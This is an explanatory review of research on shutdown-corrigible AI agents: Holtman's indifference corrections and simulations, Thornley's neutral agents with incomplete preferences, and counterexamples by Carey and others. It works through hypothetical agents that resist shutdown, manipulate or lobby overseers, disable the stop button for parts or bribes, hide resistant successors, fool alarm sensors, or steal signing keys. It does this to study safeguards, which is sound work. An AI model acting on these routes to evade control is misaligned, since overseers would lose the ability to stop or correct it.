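The agent in this second world still meets Holtman's formal definition of indifference. He proves that it acts the same way no matter who controls the signal that updates its rewards.

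### What an all-knowing agent can show

An all-knowing agent is a demanding test of incentives because it considers every sequence of actions open to it and predicts the results perfectly. It skips a preparatory step only if the step brings no net benefit, whereas a weaker agent might have missed the opportunity. The simulator is also fast enough to test many settings. All the runs in the main paper take less than two seconds in total on a single processor core.

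Holtman used the arm partly to check his program, by confirming that it reproduced the failure Soares and colleagues had predicted. He adds that it would be valuable for someone to rewrite the simulator from scratch, to increase confidence in the results.

The agent can choose only from the actions that Holtman wrote into the program. It can't design an arm that uses fewer resources, or find a way of influencing people that he didn't think of. It had no self-sabotage device until he thought of one and added it. The simulations can therefore show that a listed action isn't worth the known amount of resources it uses, but not that every possible action uses resources.

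The people in the simulation are also very simple. They press the button on schedule unless the agent lobbies them, and each lobbying action changes the time of the press by a fixed amount. The simulation also assumes that lobbying means giving up one car. It doesn't show how much effort it would take to manipulate real people.

A real agent would have to estimate both the resources a step would use and the gain from it. Holtman argues that an agent with an imperfect model of the world should discount predictions it is unsure about, because it would otherwise favor actions whose rewards the model overestimates. If a model error made the arm appear to use no material, resource use would not deter the agent, even if the arm actually used a great deal.

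Holtman's 2020 paper describes a learning version of his agent. Its indifference is built into how it plans, so it is indifferent from the moment it starts running, however little it knows. A resource cost can deter the agent only after it learns that the step uses up resources. Holtman similarly argues that an agent penalized for side effects can't reliably avoid them while it is still learning what its actions do. He expects developers to train the agent in simulation before using it in the real world, which would give it a chance to learn about costs first.

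A trained agent also might not have the intended reward function. Holtman debated this with a researcher in the comments on *New paper* (2019), the post announcing his work. The researcher argued that the approach makes an extremely strong assumption about developers' ability to choose an agent's goals. Even an agent trained on a carefully designed reward may not learn to act on that reward in every situation.

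Holtman agreed that some of the indifference might be lost in training. He would prefer to train the agent first and then add the correction directly. This is straightforward for an agent that explicitly scores its options and picks the best, like the one in the factory. The researcher replied that a trained system might be too opaque for anyone to add a correction, and that the agent could act dangerously during training. Holtman said he didn't know whether or how developers could make such a change to a neural network.

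## Theory: agents that will not pay to change when they are shut down

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes a pattern of preferences that developers could reward an agent for showing during training, whereas Holtman would add his correction after training. Thornley argues that an agent with these preferences would use no resources to hasten or delay its shutdown. A small resource cost would then be enough to stop it from resisting.

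A year earlier, in *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) was less hopeful about resource costs. He accepted that tampering with a shutdown button usually takes time, energy and computing power that the agent could have put into its goal, but he didn't think people could rely on this to keep a powerful agent under control. The two papers are consistent because the earlier one deals with agents that have ordinary preferences.

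### What a patient agent will pay

Ordinary preferences here are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or finds them exactly equal. They are transitive if an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

Thornley considers an agent of this kind that is also minimally patient, meaning that in at least one case it accepts less now in return for more later. He proves that in some cases this agent will give up part of its goal earlier to influence whether people press the button later.

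The proof is easier to follow with numbers, which are only illustrative. Suppose an agent that discovers facts can find 6 in the first period and 2 in the second. It would accept one fewer in the first period if that brought two more in the second, so it prefers 5 then 4 to 6 then 2. It would refuse the opposite trade, so it prefers 6 then 2 to 7 then 0. People may press the button after the first period, which would leave the agent with 6 facts and a shutdown. There are three possibilities:

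- The agent prefers 6 then 2 to 6 then shutdown. By transitivity it also prefers 5 then 4 to 6 then shutdown, so it will give up a fact early on to keep running.
- The agent prefers 6 then shutdown to 6 then 2. It then also prefers 6 then shutdown to 7 then 0, so it will give up a fact early on to get the button pressed.
- The agent finds the two equal. Both results then follow.

In the first case, the agent gets two extra facts along with the unpressed button, so the theorem doesn't show that it would pay for the unpressed button alone.

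The theorem also doesn't set a fixed limit on how much the agent will sacrifice to prevent a press of the shutdown button. The agent will give up as much as it would for any other later gain, and a more patient agent will give up more. Suppose an agent maximizes its total discounted output and is sure it can prevent a press. If continuing to run would bring it 10 units in the next step, it will sacrifice up to 5 units now if it values output in the next step half as much as output now, up to 9 if it discounts by 10%, as Holtman's factory agent did, and up to 10 if it doesn't discount at all.

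Developers could make the agent impatient so that it would give up less to change when it is shut down, but it would then lose most of its usefulness. Every action begins a new timestep, so an agent without even minimal patience would look only one action ahead. Thornley says such agents would appear to us to be "flailing wildly".

### Missing preferences

Thornley's solution is to train an agent with incomplete preferences. An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. If the options are tied, any improvement to one of them, however small, makes the agent choose it. Holtman's compensation produces this kind of tie between a press and no press. The agent may instead have what decision theorists call a preferential gap, a lack of preference that persists through at least some improvements.

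Thornley illustrates a gap with a choice of ice cream. A customer may have no preference between pistachio and mint, and still have none when the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Giving each flavour a score can't represent these preferences, because plain mint and mint with chips would both have to score the same as pistachio.

He proposes a gap of this kind between possible courses of events, which he calls trajectories, that end in shutdown at different times. A trajectory's length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. The agent should have preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between any two of different lengths. An agent that makes paperclips would prefer a short trajectory with five paperclips to an equally short one with four, but it would have no preference between a short one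 with five and a long one with either five or five million.

Thornley shows that an agent with complete preferences can rarely be indifferent between trajectories of different lengths. Suppose an agent can discover between zero and five facts in either a short trajectory or a long one, which gives 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory. If it always prefers more facts at a given length, an agent with complete preferences can be indifferent in at most 6 of these pairs and must have a preference in the other 30. An agent with preferences only between trajectories of the same length has no preference in any of the 36.

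A preferential gap between shutting down and carrying on removes the need for the balancing that makes compensation difficult, because the agent would still have no preference between them if one became more attractive. If the agent were merely indifferent, that improvement would make it prefer the better option.

The gap in the agent's preferences must be wider than the ones people usually have. Thornley would prefer the pistachio if the shop put raisins in the mint, but his agent must lack a preference no matter how good or bad one of the trajectories becomes. He sees no reason to think that such gaps have a maximum size.

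He uses "preference" to mean only that the agent reliably chooses one option over the other. An agent without a preference chooses between them at random. Developers could therefore train an agent to have no preference between trajectories of different lengths by lowering its reward when it keeps choosing trajectories of the same length.

### From random choice to neutrality

Thornley argues that outside training an agent never chooses between definite lengths, because people may still shut down an agent that resists and may leave a compliant one running. For example, resisting might lead to early shutdown with probability 0.01 and late shutdown with probability 0.99, and allowing shutdown might reverse those numbers. This is a reply to the objection that an agent choosing at random between lengths might also choose at random between allowing shutdown and resisting it, which would be a poor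 safeguard.

He argues that any competent agent will see its options this way. If an agent gave some length a probability of zero, no later evidence could raise it, and the agent would accept absurd bets against that length.

The agent's real choices are therefore between gambles, so Thornley has to extend the agent's lack of preference to them. He argues that the agent will prefer one gamble to another only if both could produce exactly the same trajectory lengths. The difficult case is when they share only some lengths. Suppose option A always brings $3 and a short trajectory, while option B brings $2 and a short trajectory two times in three, and otherwise $5 and a long one. Thornley argues that the agent must have no preference between such gambles, even though A is better whenever the lengths match and the agent never considers it worse. He constructs six gambles, starting with A and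 B, in which that reason for preferring A would also favour each gamble over the next and the last over A, making the agent's preferences circular.

He then adds the condition that an agent with no preference among several outcomes won't spend resources to make some of them more likely. For example, an agent fetching coffee might be able to bring back either of two identical cups. Training wouldn't discourage it from choosing at random. But if it bribed the barista to hand over the right-hand cup more often, it would waste its user's money, and training would correct that.

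The identical cups are tied, but the agent also needs this condition to hold across a preferential gap, where one outcome may be far more valuable to its user than another. Thornley argues for extending the condition to gaps on the grounds that the alternative would be odd. An ice cream customer who is content to let a spinning wheel pick the flavour on Monday, when choosing directly is free, has no apparent reason to bribe the shop to bias the wheel on Tuesday.

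Together, the two conditions imply neutrality. When two options leave the same shutdown times possible, a neutral agent always chooses one over the other if it is at least as good at every shutdown time and better at one or more. The agent does so regardless of how likely each shutdown time is.

### An agent that loses one paperclip

Thornley's main example is an agent that cares only about paperclips and knows that people want to shut it down. If it lets them, it makes one paperclip in the first step. Resisting uses up that paperclip but makes the agent much more likely to run for a second step, in which it would make two.

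| When shutdown comes | Chance if it allows shutdown | Paperclips if it allows shutdown | Chance if it resists | Paperclips if it resists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first step | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| After the second step | 0.1 | 3 | 0.9 | 2 |

An agent that maximises its average output resists shutdown, because resisting yields an average of 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 paperclips and allowing shutdown yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Resisting would have to cost more than 1.6 paperclips to deter this agent, which makes only one in the first step. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each possible shutdown time. If shutdown comes after the first step, allowing it yields 1 paperclip instead of 0, and if it comes after the second, 3 instead of 2. The neutral agent therefore allows shutdown, and would do so even if resisting cost only a hundredth of a paperclip. If resisting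 cost nothing, the options would yield the same amount at each shutdown time, and the agent would sometimes resist, because it chooses at random when it has no preference.

Comparing row by row is usually a mistake when the choice affects which row's outcome happens. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will be better off not paying their taxes, whether or not they go to jail. Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a shady character offers to protect a parked car for $10. Refusing leaves the owner $10 richer whether or not the windscreen gets smashed, but paying makes a smashed windscreen much less likely. Thornley replies that the reasoning fails in this case because the owner would rather pay and keep the windscreen intact than save $10 and have it smashed. The paperclip agent has no such preference for the second row over the first.

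### Keeping resistance costly

Neutrality prevents resistance only if resisting requires the agent to give up something it values. More exactly, for every way of resisting, the agent must have a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good for every possible shutdown time and better for at least one. Thornley proves that a neutral agent never resists when this condition holds, provided it never chooses an option when it prefers another available one.

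He believes that almost every situation meets it, because resisting always uses some time, energy or computing power. The agent can hardly ever use those same resources directly for what it values as well. He also says that "we can (and likely will) make resisting shutdown cost the agent resources", but he doesn't give a design for this or estimate how much it would take.

Neutrality removes the steering gain, g, from the earlier rule, k > b + g, so k only has to exceed the by-product gain, b. This condition can still fail when resistance brings a benefit of its own.

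People could also discourage resistance by training the agent to dislike it, or by pledging to stop trading with agents that resist. In 2024, Thornley doubted that a trained dislike could protect the shutdown button, because developers couldn't be confident that it was strong enough and covered enough situations. But he thinks even a "weak and patchy" dislike would help with a neutral agent, because it only has to make resisting slightly worse than not resisting.

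The same argument applies to an agent that might seek its own shutdown. In the model that Soares and colleagues use, a resource cost hardly deters an agent that can make it almost certain that the shutdown button is pressed. A neutral agent, however, ignores how likely the press is. As long as it thinks the button might stay unpressed, the cost makes manipulation worse in one of the two cases, pressed or unpressed, and no better in the other, so the agent does not manipulate the button.

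Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* also relies on a small cost, which is enough because the agent's rewards are calculated as if it could refuse updates for free. The agent can still value running longer, because the calculation already credits it with a longer run. Thornley's agent has no free way to refuse. It compares resisting with allowing shutdown as if shutdown would come at the same time either way, and it must have no preference about how long it runs.

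### What neutrality costs its users

A neutral agent won't give anything up to avoid shutdown, even when its users would want it to. Thornley describes an agent that earns money for its user and can either work or steal. Working earns $1 with a 1% chance of shutdown at the next step, while stealing earns $2 with a 99% chance. If the agent isn't shut down, it earns another $100 whichever it chose.

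On average, working is worth about $100 to the user and stealing is worth about $3. The neutral agent steals because, for each possible shutdown time, stealing leaves it a dollar better off than if it worked.

Thornley accepts this drawback but considers it limited, because people can still shut the agent down and retrain it. If they train it to dislike breaking the law, so that stealing is worth nothing to it in the first step, it will work instead. They can repeat this for each fault they find.

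Thorstad objects that the loss of performance has no upper limit. In a simple grid game of the kind developers use to train such agents, a button extends play from two steps to five. An ordinary agent presses it to reach more coins, but an agent with no preference about length presses it only some of the time, even if the extra coins are worth vastly more. Thorstad considers this a lot of performance to give up for safety, because he finds the evidence that agents would resist shutdown in a catastrophe weak. His objection is strong for tasks where much of the value comes from running longer. Retraining answers it only if people can write each thing they care about into the agent's preferences at every length.

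A neutral agent can still invest. Suppose it can add $1 to its user's account now or $3 in the next step, with a small chance that shutdown comes first. Taking the $1 is better only if shutdown does come first, so neutrality alone doesn't determine the choice. Thornley therefore extends neutrality by having the agent add up each option's value across all possible shutdown times. With equal weights, taking the $1 scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

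Developers choose the weights in training, so they can train a neutral agent to plan as though shutdown has any fixed chance of coming at each step. Thornley counts this as an advantage over Holtman's agent, which plans as though shutdown will never come. But the weights don't change when people become likely to press the button, so an agent trained to treat early shutdown as rare might also start building a second petrol line just before they press it.

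### Commitments made in advance

Neutral agents still have some reason to "manage the news", as the agent with the coin and the arm did. In Thornley's version, an agent earns $1 in each of its first two steps, and a coin toss determines whether a third step would be worth $3 or nothing. People will let the agent finish the third step if it is worth nothing, but will probably shut the agent down first if it is worth $3. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that resists shutdown only if the third step is worth $3.

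If shutdown comes before the third step, the agent has $2 with or without the robot. If it comes afterwards, the agent averages $2.50 without the robot and $3.33 with it, because the robot makes the $3 more common among the cases where the agent completes the third step. If the robot cost nothing, the agent would build it, since it would do better in the second case and equally well in the first.

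A tiny cost is not enough here. Thornley shows that a robot costing $1 would deter the agent. With equal weights, the break-even cost on his figures is about 42 cents. Without the robot, the agent's score is 2 + 2.50 = 4.50. With it, the score is 2 + 3.33 minus twice the cost, because the agent pays for the robot no matter when shutdown comes. Designers therefore again have to estimate the agent's gain from steering and set a cost that exceeds it.

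Thornley gives several reasons not to worry much about this. The agent gains only if it can commit to resisting before it sees how the coin landed. After that, resisting would only use up resources, so the agent won't do it. He also expects that committing will take resources, and that the method using the fewest will usually be one people can see.

The last point depends on neutral agents' unusual indifference to early shutdown. Suppose the agent can build its robot secretly for $1 or openly for 50 cents, and that building it openly brings a 99% chance of immediate shutdown. Of the two methods, the agent prefers the open one, because it doesn't mind an early shutdown and saves 50 cents whenever shutdown comes later. With equal weights, it would build no robot at these prices, but it would still prefer the open method if both were cheap enough to be worthwhile. People could notice a robot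 built openly and switch the agent off. This works as long as secrecy costs extra. If the secret method used fewer resources, the agent would hide the robot for the same reason.

### Preferences that fill in over time

Incomplete preferences can lead an agent into a bad series of trades. Suppose it holds a long trajectory with five facts and accepts a swap for a short one with three, since it has no preference between them. It then swaps that for a long one with four, which is worse than what it started with. An agent that foresaw this might protect itself by filling in its missing preferences. That would defeat the proposal's purpose, because an agent with a preference between a short and a long trajectory will spend resources to influence its shutdown.

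Thornley replies that the agent can make a plan and stick to it. If it has given up the long trajectory with five facts, it can refuse to end up with the long trajectory with four. Some philosophers consider this irrational, because the agent's choices depend on what it has already turned down. Thornley cares only that such an agent is possible and that developers can train one.

The problem also depends on what an agent does when it has no preference. Thornley has the agent choose at random, and contrasts this with an approach in work by John Wentworth and David Lorell, in which the agent keeps what it already has. That agent would refuse the first swap and never reach the second. Thornley objects that some choices may have no obvious starting option for the agent to keep.

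The way neutral agents treat gambles poses another threat. They can prefer one gamble to another and then reverse that preference when somebody mixes the same third outcome into both, which exposes them to other losing series of trades. Making a plan may help here too, but Thornley also expects agents to find that modifying their own preferences is difficult and takes a lot of resources, and thinks people can make it more so. As with the robot, the agent would choose the method that used the fewest resources, and he expects people to be able to see it.

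### Successors

A neutral agent might also build other agents to help with its task, and these might resist shutdown even though the original doesn't. Thornley first replies that copying is the easiest way for an AI agent to make more agents, and an exact copy of a neutral agent is neutral too. To produce a capable agent without neutrality, the original would probably have to run a training process, and would then have its own trouble getting the new agent to do what it wanted. He also thinks people could watch for this one activity more easily than for every possible kind of resistance.

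These replies show that building a resistant successor would take a lot of resources, but not that it would be a pure loss. The successor might make enough paperclips to make up for the resources used to train it. The agent might also have a reason to build it secretly. If people found out, they would probably shut down the original and fight the successor. A neutral agent ignores its own shutdown, but fighting the successor would mean fewer paperclips no matter when that shutdown comes. Secrecy would then have a by-product gain that a small resource cost might not outweigh.

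Thornley answers a related worry by pointing out that acting openly can also give an agent favorable evidence. If the agent is still running afterward, it has learned that people are willing to let it pursue its goals. He expects this to matter more than evidence of the agent's own power, because an agent will usually be less sure of what people will allow than of what it can do. This is a prediction about what agents will believe, and neutrality doesn't guarantee it. An agent convinced that people would never tolerate its successor would still have a reason to hide the successor.

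## Counterexamples: when the cost disappears, reverses or protects the wrong thing

Even if resisting shutdown always uses some resources, as Thornley expects, the agent may gain more than it uses, and only a net loss deters it. In several published counterexamples, the loss disappears or becomes a net gain, or it deters the agent from looking after equipment that people rely on.

### Taking the button apart at a profit

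In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey describes a game between a person and an AI system. The system can take a safe action, worth 1 unit to the person, or a risky one, which is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows the risky action's value, and they can advise the system. In one game out of ten, a programming error has reversed a sign in the system's goal, so it counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54.

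A system with this error takes the risky action whatever the person advises. In 5% of games, the system has the error and the risky action is harmful. These games lower the average result by 2.5 units, and no other outcome is worth more than 2 units, so the person loses on average.

An off switch that the system has to obey solves this. The person asks for the safe action and switches the system off if it does something else. They get 1 unit when the system works and nothing when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9.

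Carey then lets the system bypass the state in which the person can switch it off. He also gives it a reward for shutting down, equal to what it would otherwise expect to earn from that state onwards, which is a simple form of indifference. A slight advantage then decides what the system does. If bypassing the state slightly reduces the system's reward, the person can again average 0.9. If the system can make a small gain by reusing the switch's parts or computing resources, no instructions from the person can make the average positive.

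Carey considers the profitable case as realistic as the costly one, and calls the good result "brittle". The payment removes the steering gain but does not ensure that the resource cost exceeds the by-product gain.

More exact compensation doesn't help either. Carey considers compensation that always equals what the system would gain by avoiding shutdown. The options are then always tied, and the theory often doesn't determine which one the system will choose. Designers could have the system defer to the person whenever there is a tie, but it would then defer every time its actions could affect the chance of shutdown. Carey thinks this would defeat the purpose of giving it autonomy.

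*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent that makes paperclips and that people can correct through an input terminal. The agent could take the terminal apart to get spare parts for its sensors and machinery, a worry that Holtman traces back to Soares and colleagues. It could also turn the terminal's scrap metal into paperclips.

Holtman's remedy is to ensure the agent always has a source of the same materials that takes fewer resources to use. People would put the terminal far from the factory and keep a steady supply of parts and metal close by. He adds that the supply should be easy to recognise, because the agent learns about its surroundings from observation.

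This is a good reply because it reduces the by-product gain, so a small cost can be enough, but only while the supply lasts. In the earlier example, a working sensor was worth 3 units, and a storeroom of spare parts reduced the gain from using the switch's parts to 1. If taking the switch apart costs 2 units, the agent leaves it alone while the storeroom has stock and dismantles it once the stock runs out.

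### When somebody else pays

An outsider can also cover the cost. Holtman simulates this in the car factory with a creature he calls the Bribal Cat. Just before the third step, the cat offers the agent finished petrol cars in return for replacing its correction, f_c, with one that does nothing. The agent refuses 4 cars and accepts 6. Without the correction, it then lobbies for a later button press.

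Holtman doesn't explain why the price is so low, but his settings suggest a reason. After the bribe, the uncorrected agent has time for about seven lobbying actions, and each uses up one car. Discounted to the moment of the bribe, these cars are worth about 4.7, between the offer the agent refuses and the one it accepts. The price would then cover only the lost production, because people's control over the factory has no value to the agent.

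The agent can predict the bribe, so the bribe also affects what it does beforehand. At some levels of lobbying power, the agent lobbies in the first two steps, while its correction is still in place. Holtman explains that it is creating the conditions in which its uncorrected successor will do best by the original standard. At a lobbying power of 1.5, it makes the button press happen earlier, presumably so that the successor has no reason to waste cars on lobbying.

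Holtman then adds a penalty of 10,000 units for any change to the reward function. A petrol car is worth 2 units, so the penalty raises the number of cars the agent requires by 5,000. It now refuses 5,004 cars and accepts 5,006.

He warns against setting such a penalty too high. The agent would put a lot of resources into protecting its reward function, even against hazards as unlikely as a giant meteorite. It would also be easy to blackmail. If someone threatened to change its reward function unless it handed over two cars, it would give them up even if the threat wasn't very credible. With a penalty of 10,000, giving up two cars is worthwhile if it removes a threat that has more than about a 1 in 2,500 chance of being carried out.

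An agent could also be bribed to disable the button. If an indifferent agent leaves the button alone because disabling it costs one car, it should disable it for anyone who offers two cars. Holtman didn't simulate this, but he warns that a clever attacker might create conditions where the baseline goal gives the agent a reason to press or disable the button. He considers it most dangerous if the agent disables the button silently. If disabling the button cost more, a bribe would have to be larger, but it would still be possible.

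Holtman replies more broadly that no agent can be corrigible in every possible world. He imagines an unstoppable weasel that chews through the wiring of the agent's computing core, which no design could survive. Any proof of corrigibility therefore has to assume something about what the world contains. A proof that relies on a resource cost has to assume, among other things, that nobody will pay the agent more than the step costs, and people have to ensure this by other means.

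### When blocking the button makes threats work

The agent in Holtman's 2021 paper plans its actions in an imagined world where the stop button has no effect on it, then takes those actions in the real world. It has no direct reason to spend resources on the button, because a press wouldn't interrupt its plans in the imagined world.

Holtman describes an indirect reason for an agent to block access to the button. A paperclip-making agent might consider threatening to kill everyone unless they help it make more paperclips. If its model of people is accurate, it will predict that the threat is more likely to work once it has blocked access to the button. The button does nothing in the agent's imagined world, but the people there presumably still believe it works and would try to use it before giving in.

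Holtman gives no figures, but a made-up example illustrates how large the by-product gain could be. Suppose people's help is worth 1,000 units to the agent, and a threat succeeds 10% of the time if they can reach the button and 60% of the time if they can't. Blocking the button is then worth (0.6 − 0.1) × 1,000 = 500 units, so a cost of 5 or even 50 units would not deter the agent. Without blocking the button, the agent would lose much of the benefit of the threat, so the two steps aren't separable here.

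Holtman answers that people and automated monitors should watch for this move and press the button before the agent can block it. If the agent predicts that they will always press it in time, it has no reason to try. In the example, the agent's expected gain from trying is 500 units times its chance of blocking the button in time, so a cost of 5 units is enough to deter it if that chance is below 1%. Good monitoring and a resource cost therefore support each other, provided the agent knows how good the monitoring is.

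Holtman's second defence automatically stops the agent when the total it expects to achieve exceeds a set limit. A very promising plan for coercion would trigger it before the agent took the first step. If the plan has a good chance of success but the expected total stays within the limit, he accepts that the agent has become unsafe.

He also suggests that designers who can edit the agent's model of the world could give the people in it weapons or allies they don't really have, which would make the agent less willing to start a fight. But he warns that this could make an agent with an input terminal more dangerous, because of effects like the imagined attack on the car factory described earlier.

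### When the cost discourages upkeep

A small cost deters an indifferent agent from anything that doesn't help its baseline goal, including work that people want it to do. Holtman shows this by adding a fault to the car factory. The equipment for building electric cars stops working in the tenth step unless the agent gives up one petrol car in the third step to prevent it.

The uncorrected agent gives up the car, but the agent with f_c doesn't. After people press the button, it builds electric cars for three steps and then does nothing until the factory closes.

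Going by Holtman's settings, the electric cars the agent fails to build are worth about 39 units in the third step, under the rewards that apply after the button press. Preventing the fault would have cost 2 units. But the agent plans as though the press will never come, so it ignores those 39 units, and even a cost of a hundredth of a car would have deterred it from preventing the fault.

In *Human Control*, Carey and Tom Everitt note that an indifferent agent also has no need to preserve equipment that it uses only for shutting down. Their proof that indifference leads to obedience must therefore assume that the agent will still be able to obey, whatever it did earlier to pursue its task. This assumption fails if obeying depends on equipment whose upkeep takes resources away from the task.

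Holtman fixes this by adding a large penalty to the baseline goal. The agent loses 10,000 units in any step where an agent with only the new rewards could no longer earn at least 5 units from then on. With this penalty, the agent gives up the petrol car and prevents the fault. The penalty doesn't depend on when people press the button, so it gives the agent no reason to lobby. Holtman also adds a sixth requirement to the five from Soares and colleagues, which is that the reward should give the agent a reason to maintain the sensors and machinery it needs for an at least minimally successful shutdown.

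The penalty protects only what its formula measures, which is whether an agent that already has the new rewards could act on them. It does not measure whether people can still deliver those rewards by pressing the button, so a broken button would not trigger it. In another example, from Holtman, the agent builds a second production line that makes only petrol engines. The rewards after the button is pressed count only finished cars, so the agent has no incentive to make sure that anyone can stop the engine line.

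A penalty of this size could also bring back the problems Holtman described for the penalty against bribes. The agent might overspend on protecting its electric car equipment, or give in to anyone who threatened to destroy it.

In a later paper, Holtman extends the idea to a wider range of possible future tasks. The agent loses reward if it becomes unable to do any of them, which discourages it from specialising too much in its current task. People can adjust these penalties through the input terminal.

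Another approach is to make the safer option cheaper. If a second production line costs the same with or without a stop function, an indifferent agent has no preference between the two. Holtman suggests that if agents usually buy components on the open market, society could ensure that those with a stop function are always cheaper. A small price difference would then lead the agent to build lines that people can stop. The agent's reluctance to spend resources would help people keep control, but only over equipment that people can sell or subsidise.

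Carey and Everitt discuss a different correction, causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent plans for two futures, one in which people tell it to shut down and one in which they don't. It gives each a weight that its actions can't change, so it has a reason to prepare for both. In the factory, an agent with equal weights would find upkeep worthwhile if it cost 2 units in each future and saved 39 in one of them.

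A resource cost should still deter this agent from manipulation, because a step that only makes shutdown more or less likely uses up resources and brings no benefit, whether or not shutdown happens. Carey and Everitt prove that causal indifference needs weaker assumptions than ordinary indifference. It requires only that some course of action would leave the agent able to obey, even if other actions would leave it unable to.

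But *Human Control* also points out that causal indifference gives the agent no incentive to keep people properly informed. The agent may not have a reason to protect the whole button either, depending on which event designers model as the instruction. If they choose a person's decision to stop the agent, the agent has a reason to maintain whatever carries that decision to its computing core. If they choose the signal's arrival at the core, the agent plans as though the signal will arrive even if the button is broken.

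### When the agent never weighs the cost

A cost can deter an agent only from actions it chooses by comparing costs and benefits. Many learning agents also take some actions at random to find out what happens. Holtman points out that such an action could damage a safety mechanism by accident. Raising the cost wouldn't prevent this, because the agent doesn't weigh costs when it acts at random.

He suggests fitting the safety zones described earlier with burglar-alarm sensors and switching off fully random actions when they detect an intrusion. This could stop the agent from causing further damage at random, but not from entering the zone at random. Distance would help prevent random entry, as it does with spare parts, because an agent far from the button is less likely to damage it by chance.

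### When the agent outgrows the cost

The resource cost of a step depends on how much of a resource the step uses and what else the agent could have done with that resource. Both can change as the agent becomes more capable, and so can its gain from the step. None of these papers works out the combined effect of these changes.

Suppose the agent earns 10 units an hour. A preparatory step takes an hour and has a steering gain of 5 units because the agent's indifference is imperfect. The agent then becomes ten times as productive, and its steering gain also grows tenfold, to 50 units.

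| Situation | Resource cost | Steering gain | Does the cost deter the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10 | 5 | yes |
| Ten times as productive, step still takes an hour | 100 | 50 | yes |
| Ten times as productive, step takes six minutes | 10 | 50 | no |
| Ten times as productive, with more machine time than it can use | 0 | 50 | no |

Growth does no harm if the step keeps using the same share of the agent's productive time. It becomes a problem if the agent finds a quicker method, has spare resources, or needs a fixed amount of material for the step, as the factory agent with 90% of its compensation did for lobbying.

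If the agent is exactly indifferent and the step is separable, only the last row is a concern, because a quicker method still leaves some resource cost but spare machine time reduces it to zero.

Holtman proposes limiting what an agent can gain from tampering. In his example, an agent whose reward depends on a sensor that counts paperclips could tamper with the sensor or its own computing core to record an enormous number. This would be tempting even with a 1% chance of success. He therefore limits the reward to 5,000 paperclips per step, a high estimate of what the agent could ever make. With the 10% discount used in the car factory example, the most it can earn over its whole future is 50,000. The agent still loses the same production by tampering, and he expects the limit alone to be enough in some cases.

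The limit has to suit the agent for its entire lifetime, so Holtman suggests that people adjust it through an input terminal. A limit far above the agent's output leaves it with a strong motive to tamper. If the limit is 5,000 paperclips per step, an agent that makes only 10 could still gain up to 4,990 per step by tampering. Holtman doesn't discuss the problem with a limit that is too low. An agent that can make 6,000 paperclips per step but gets no reward beyond the 5,000 limit can use a sixth of its capacity for preparatory steps without losing any reward. People would have to keep raising the limit as the agent's capacity grew.

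An agent may also find a method that uses fewer resources or is more reliable. Holtman puts safety zones around the paperclip sensor and the computing core, and sets the penalty for triggering their alarms at 200 times the most that tampering could gain. An agent with a 99% chance of avoiding detection is still deterred, because its expected penalty is twice that maximum gain. On these figures, however, the penalty no longer deters an agent whose chance of avoiding detection is above about 99.5%.

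Holtman acknowledges that a highly intelligent agent might find a way to fool the alarm sensors without using many resources. Raising the penalty would help only if the method sometimes failed. A higher penalty would also encourage the agent to build defences around the zones, which would waste resources and might endanger bystanders.

Instead, he suggests a decoy. A separate zone surrounds a button that earns the agent more than it could gain by tampering anywhere else. The penalty for entering this zone is larger than that reward, but smaller than the penalties for the other zones. An agent with limited resources that learns to fool the sensors should therefore go for the decoy first. Pressing the button shuts the agent down. The agent plans as though this won't happen, so it has no reason to disable the shutdown mechanism beforehand.

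The automatic stop described earlier can also help when an agent gains intelligence or resources, because it triggers when the agent expects to achieve more than a set limit. Designers could set that limit at the highest level for which they have checked that preparatory steps cost enough to deter the agent. However, Holtman points out that the agent might build a more capable sub-agent and exceed the limit only after the sub-agent has started running. The mechanism would then stop the original agent but not the sub-agent.

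## Design: making the step expensive, and what security and economics show

A button's hardware can make tampering with it use more resources, for example if the button is behind a thick wall. This deters an agent only if the agent recognises that steel and machine hours used to get through the wall are no longer available for making cars. Holtman expects any generally capable agent to treat resources as interchangeable in this way, either because it works this out itself or because its designers build it in.

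### A stop signal the agent would have to forge

Engineers may not be able to make pressing and disabling the button equally hard. Holtman advises them to maximise the resources needed to disable it, because a silently disabled button is the more dangerous failure. His example is a button that works in reverse.

People run a remote operations centre, which keeps sending the agent new messages that permit it to continue using its current rewards. The centre signs each message with a private key, a secret number needed to produce signatures that anyone can check. A process inside the agent's computing core checks that the messages keep arriving and treats a stop as a button press. To stop the agent, people tell the centre to stop sending messages.

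An agent could disable an ordinary button by cutting a wire, but in this design cutting the wire stops the messages, which counts as a press. To disable the button, the agent would need the private key and a fake centre that sends correctly signed messages. It could in theory crack the encryption, but that would take a very large amount of resources. It could instead attack the real centre and steal the key, but people can use physical, computer and institutional security to make that require a lot of resources too. The agent could also tamper with the checking process in its own core, but Holtman expects it to protect that process for the same reason it protects the rest of its reward function.

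The resource cost of disabling this button depends on whichever way of getting the key uses the fewest resources. Suppose cracking the encryption would take a million units of the agent's output, breaking into the centre would take 5,000, and bribing an employee with access would take 20. The resource cost is then 20 units, and stronger encryption would not change it. Rules about who can use the key may matter more than the strength of the encryption.

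The design does much less to stop the agent from causing a press. Anything that blocks the messages causes one, so the arm in the coin example could be a small relay that disconnects the antenna when the coin lands tails. If the relay brings no other benefit, the resources needed to build it are enough to deter an exactly indifferent agent. Designers who can't count on exact indifference also have to protect the receiver. They also have to accept that a network failure will stop the factory. This fits Holtman's priorities, since losing production to an unnecessary stop is less serious than losing control because the button is disabled.

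The safety zone described earlier protects both the receiver and the core, but only against objects placed inside the zone. An agent could jam the receiver with a transmitter outside the zone without losing reward, though it would still need resources to build and power the transmitter.

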